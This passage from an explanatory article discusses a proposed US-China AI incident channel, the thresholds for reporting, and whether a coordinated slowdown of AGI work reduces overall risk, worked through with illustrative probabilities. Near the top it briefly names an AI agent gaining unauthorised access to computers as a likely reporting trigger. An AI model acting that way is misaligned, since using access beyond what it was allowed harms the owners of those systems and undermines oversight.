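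The incident channel will still need a threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would require governments to report many incidents like the Hugging Face attack, but Chan's might not have covered that attack because it did so little damage. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

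A warning is a very small joint response, but it would give officials practice in agreeing on what counts as a trigger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up.

China's public position is friendlier to international rules than Trump's, but no more specific about slowing down. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That would give countries far from the frontier a say over those near it. The MIRI draft, by contrast, gives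 most of the power to the United States and China because no agreement would work without them.

### Whether slowing helps the least careful developer

The developers who agree to slow down are probably the ones who worry most about safety. If they fall behind, a less careful developer may build the first AGI. Amodei makes a similar argument about countries, opposing a pause partly because authoritarian states might get there first. He also thinks a leading company is better able to pull others towards better safety practices, so careful developers might lose influence if they fall behind. But he concedes that a company can still do this to some extent without being in the lead.

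Amodei defended pacing in his September essay by claiming that a modest, coordinated slowdown would give researchers time without sacrificing the American lead. That holds for one six-week stop, which would leave at least three quarters of a six-month lead. A slowdown of a year or two, which he said could greatly reduce the risk, would use up that lead unless chip controls or copying kept the holdouts back. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so it would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, but as slowly as the United States could without losing.

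A delay reduces the overall risk only if it makes the leader's AGI safe enough to offset the greater chance that a rival finishes first. Suppose a careful leader's AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival's has a 30% chance, and only the first AGI matters. If the rival has a 20% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 14%. Now suppose a delay lets the leader cut its own risk to 8%. If the rival's chance of finishing first rises to 25%, the overall risk falls to 13.5%. If it rises to 30%, the overall risk increases to 14.6%. With these invented numbers, the delay reduces the overall risk as long as the rival's chance stays below about 27%.

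The result also changes if the leader shares what it learns. If the same safety method cut the rival's risk from 30% to 24%, the overall risk would fall to 12.8% even if the rival had a 30% chance of winning. The leader would have to choose carefully what to share, because some safety methods also make models more capable and could help the rival win.
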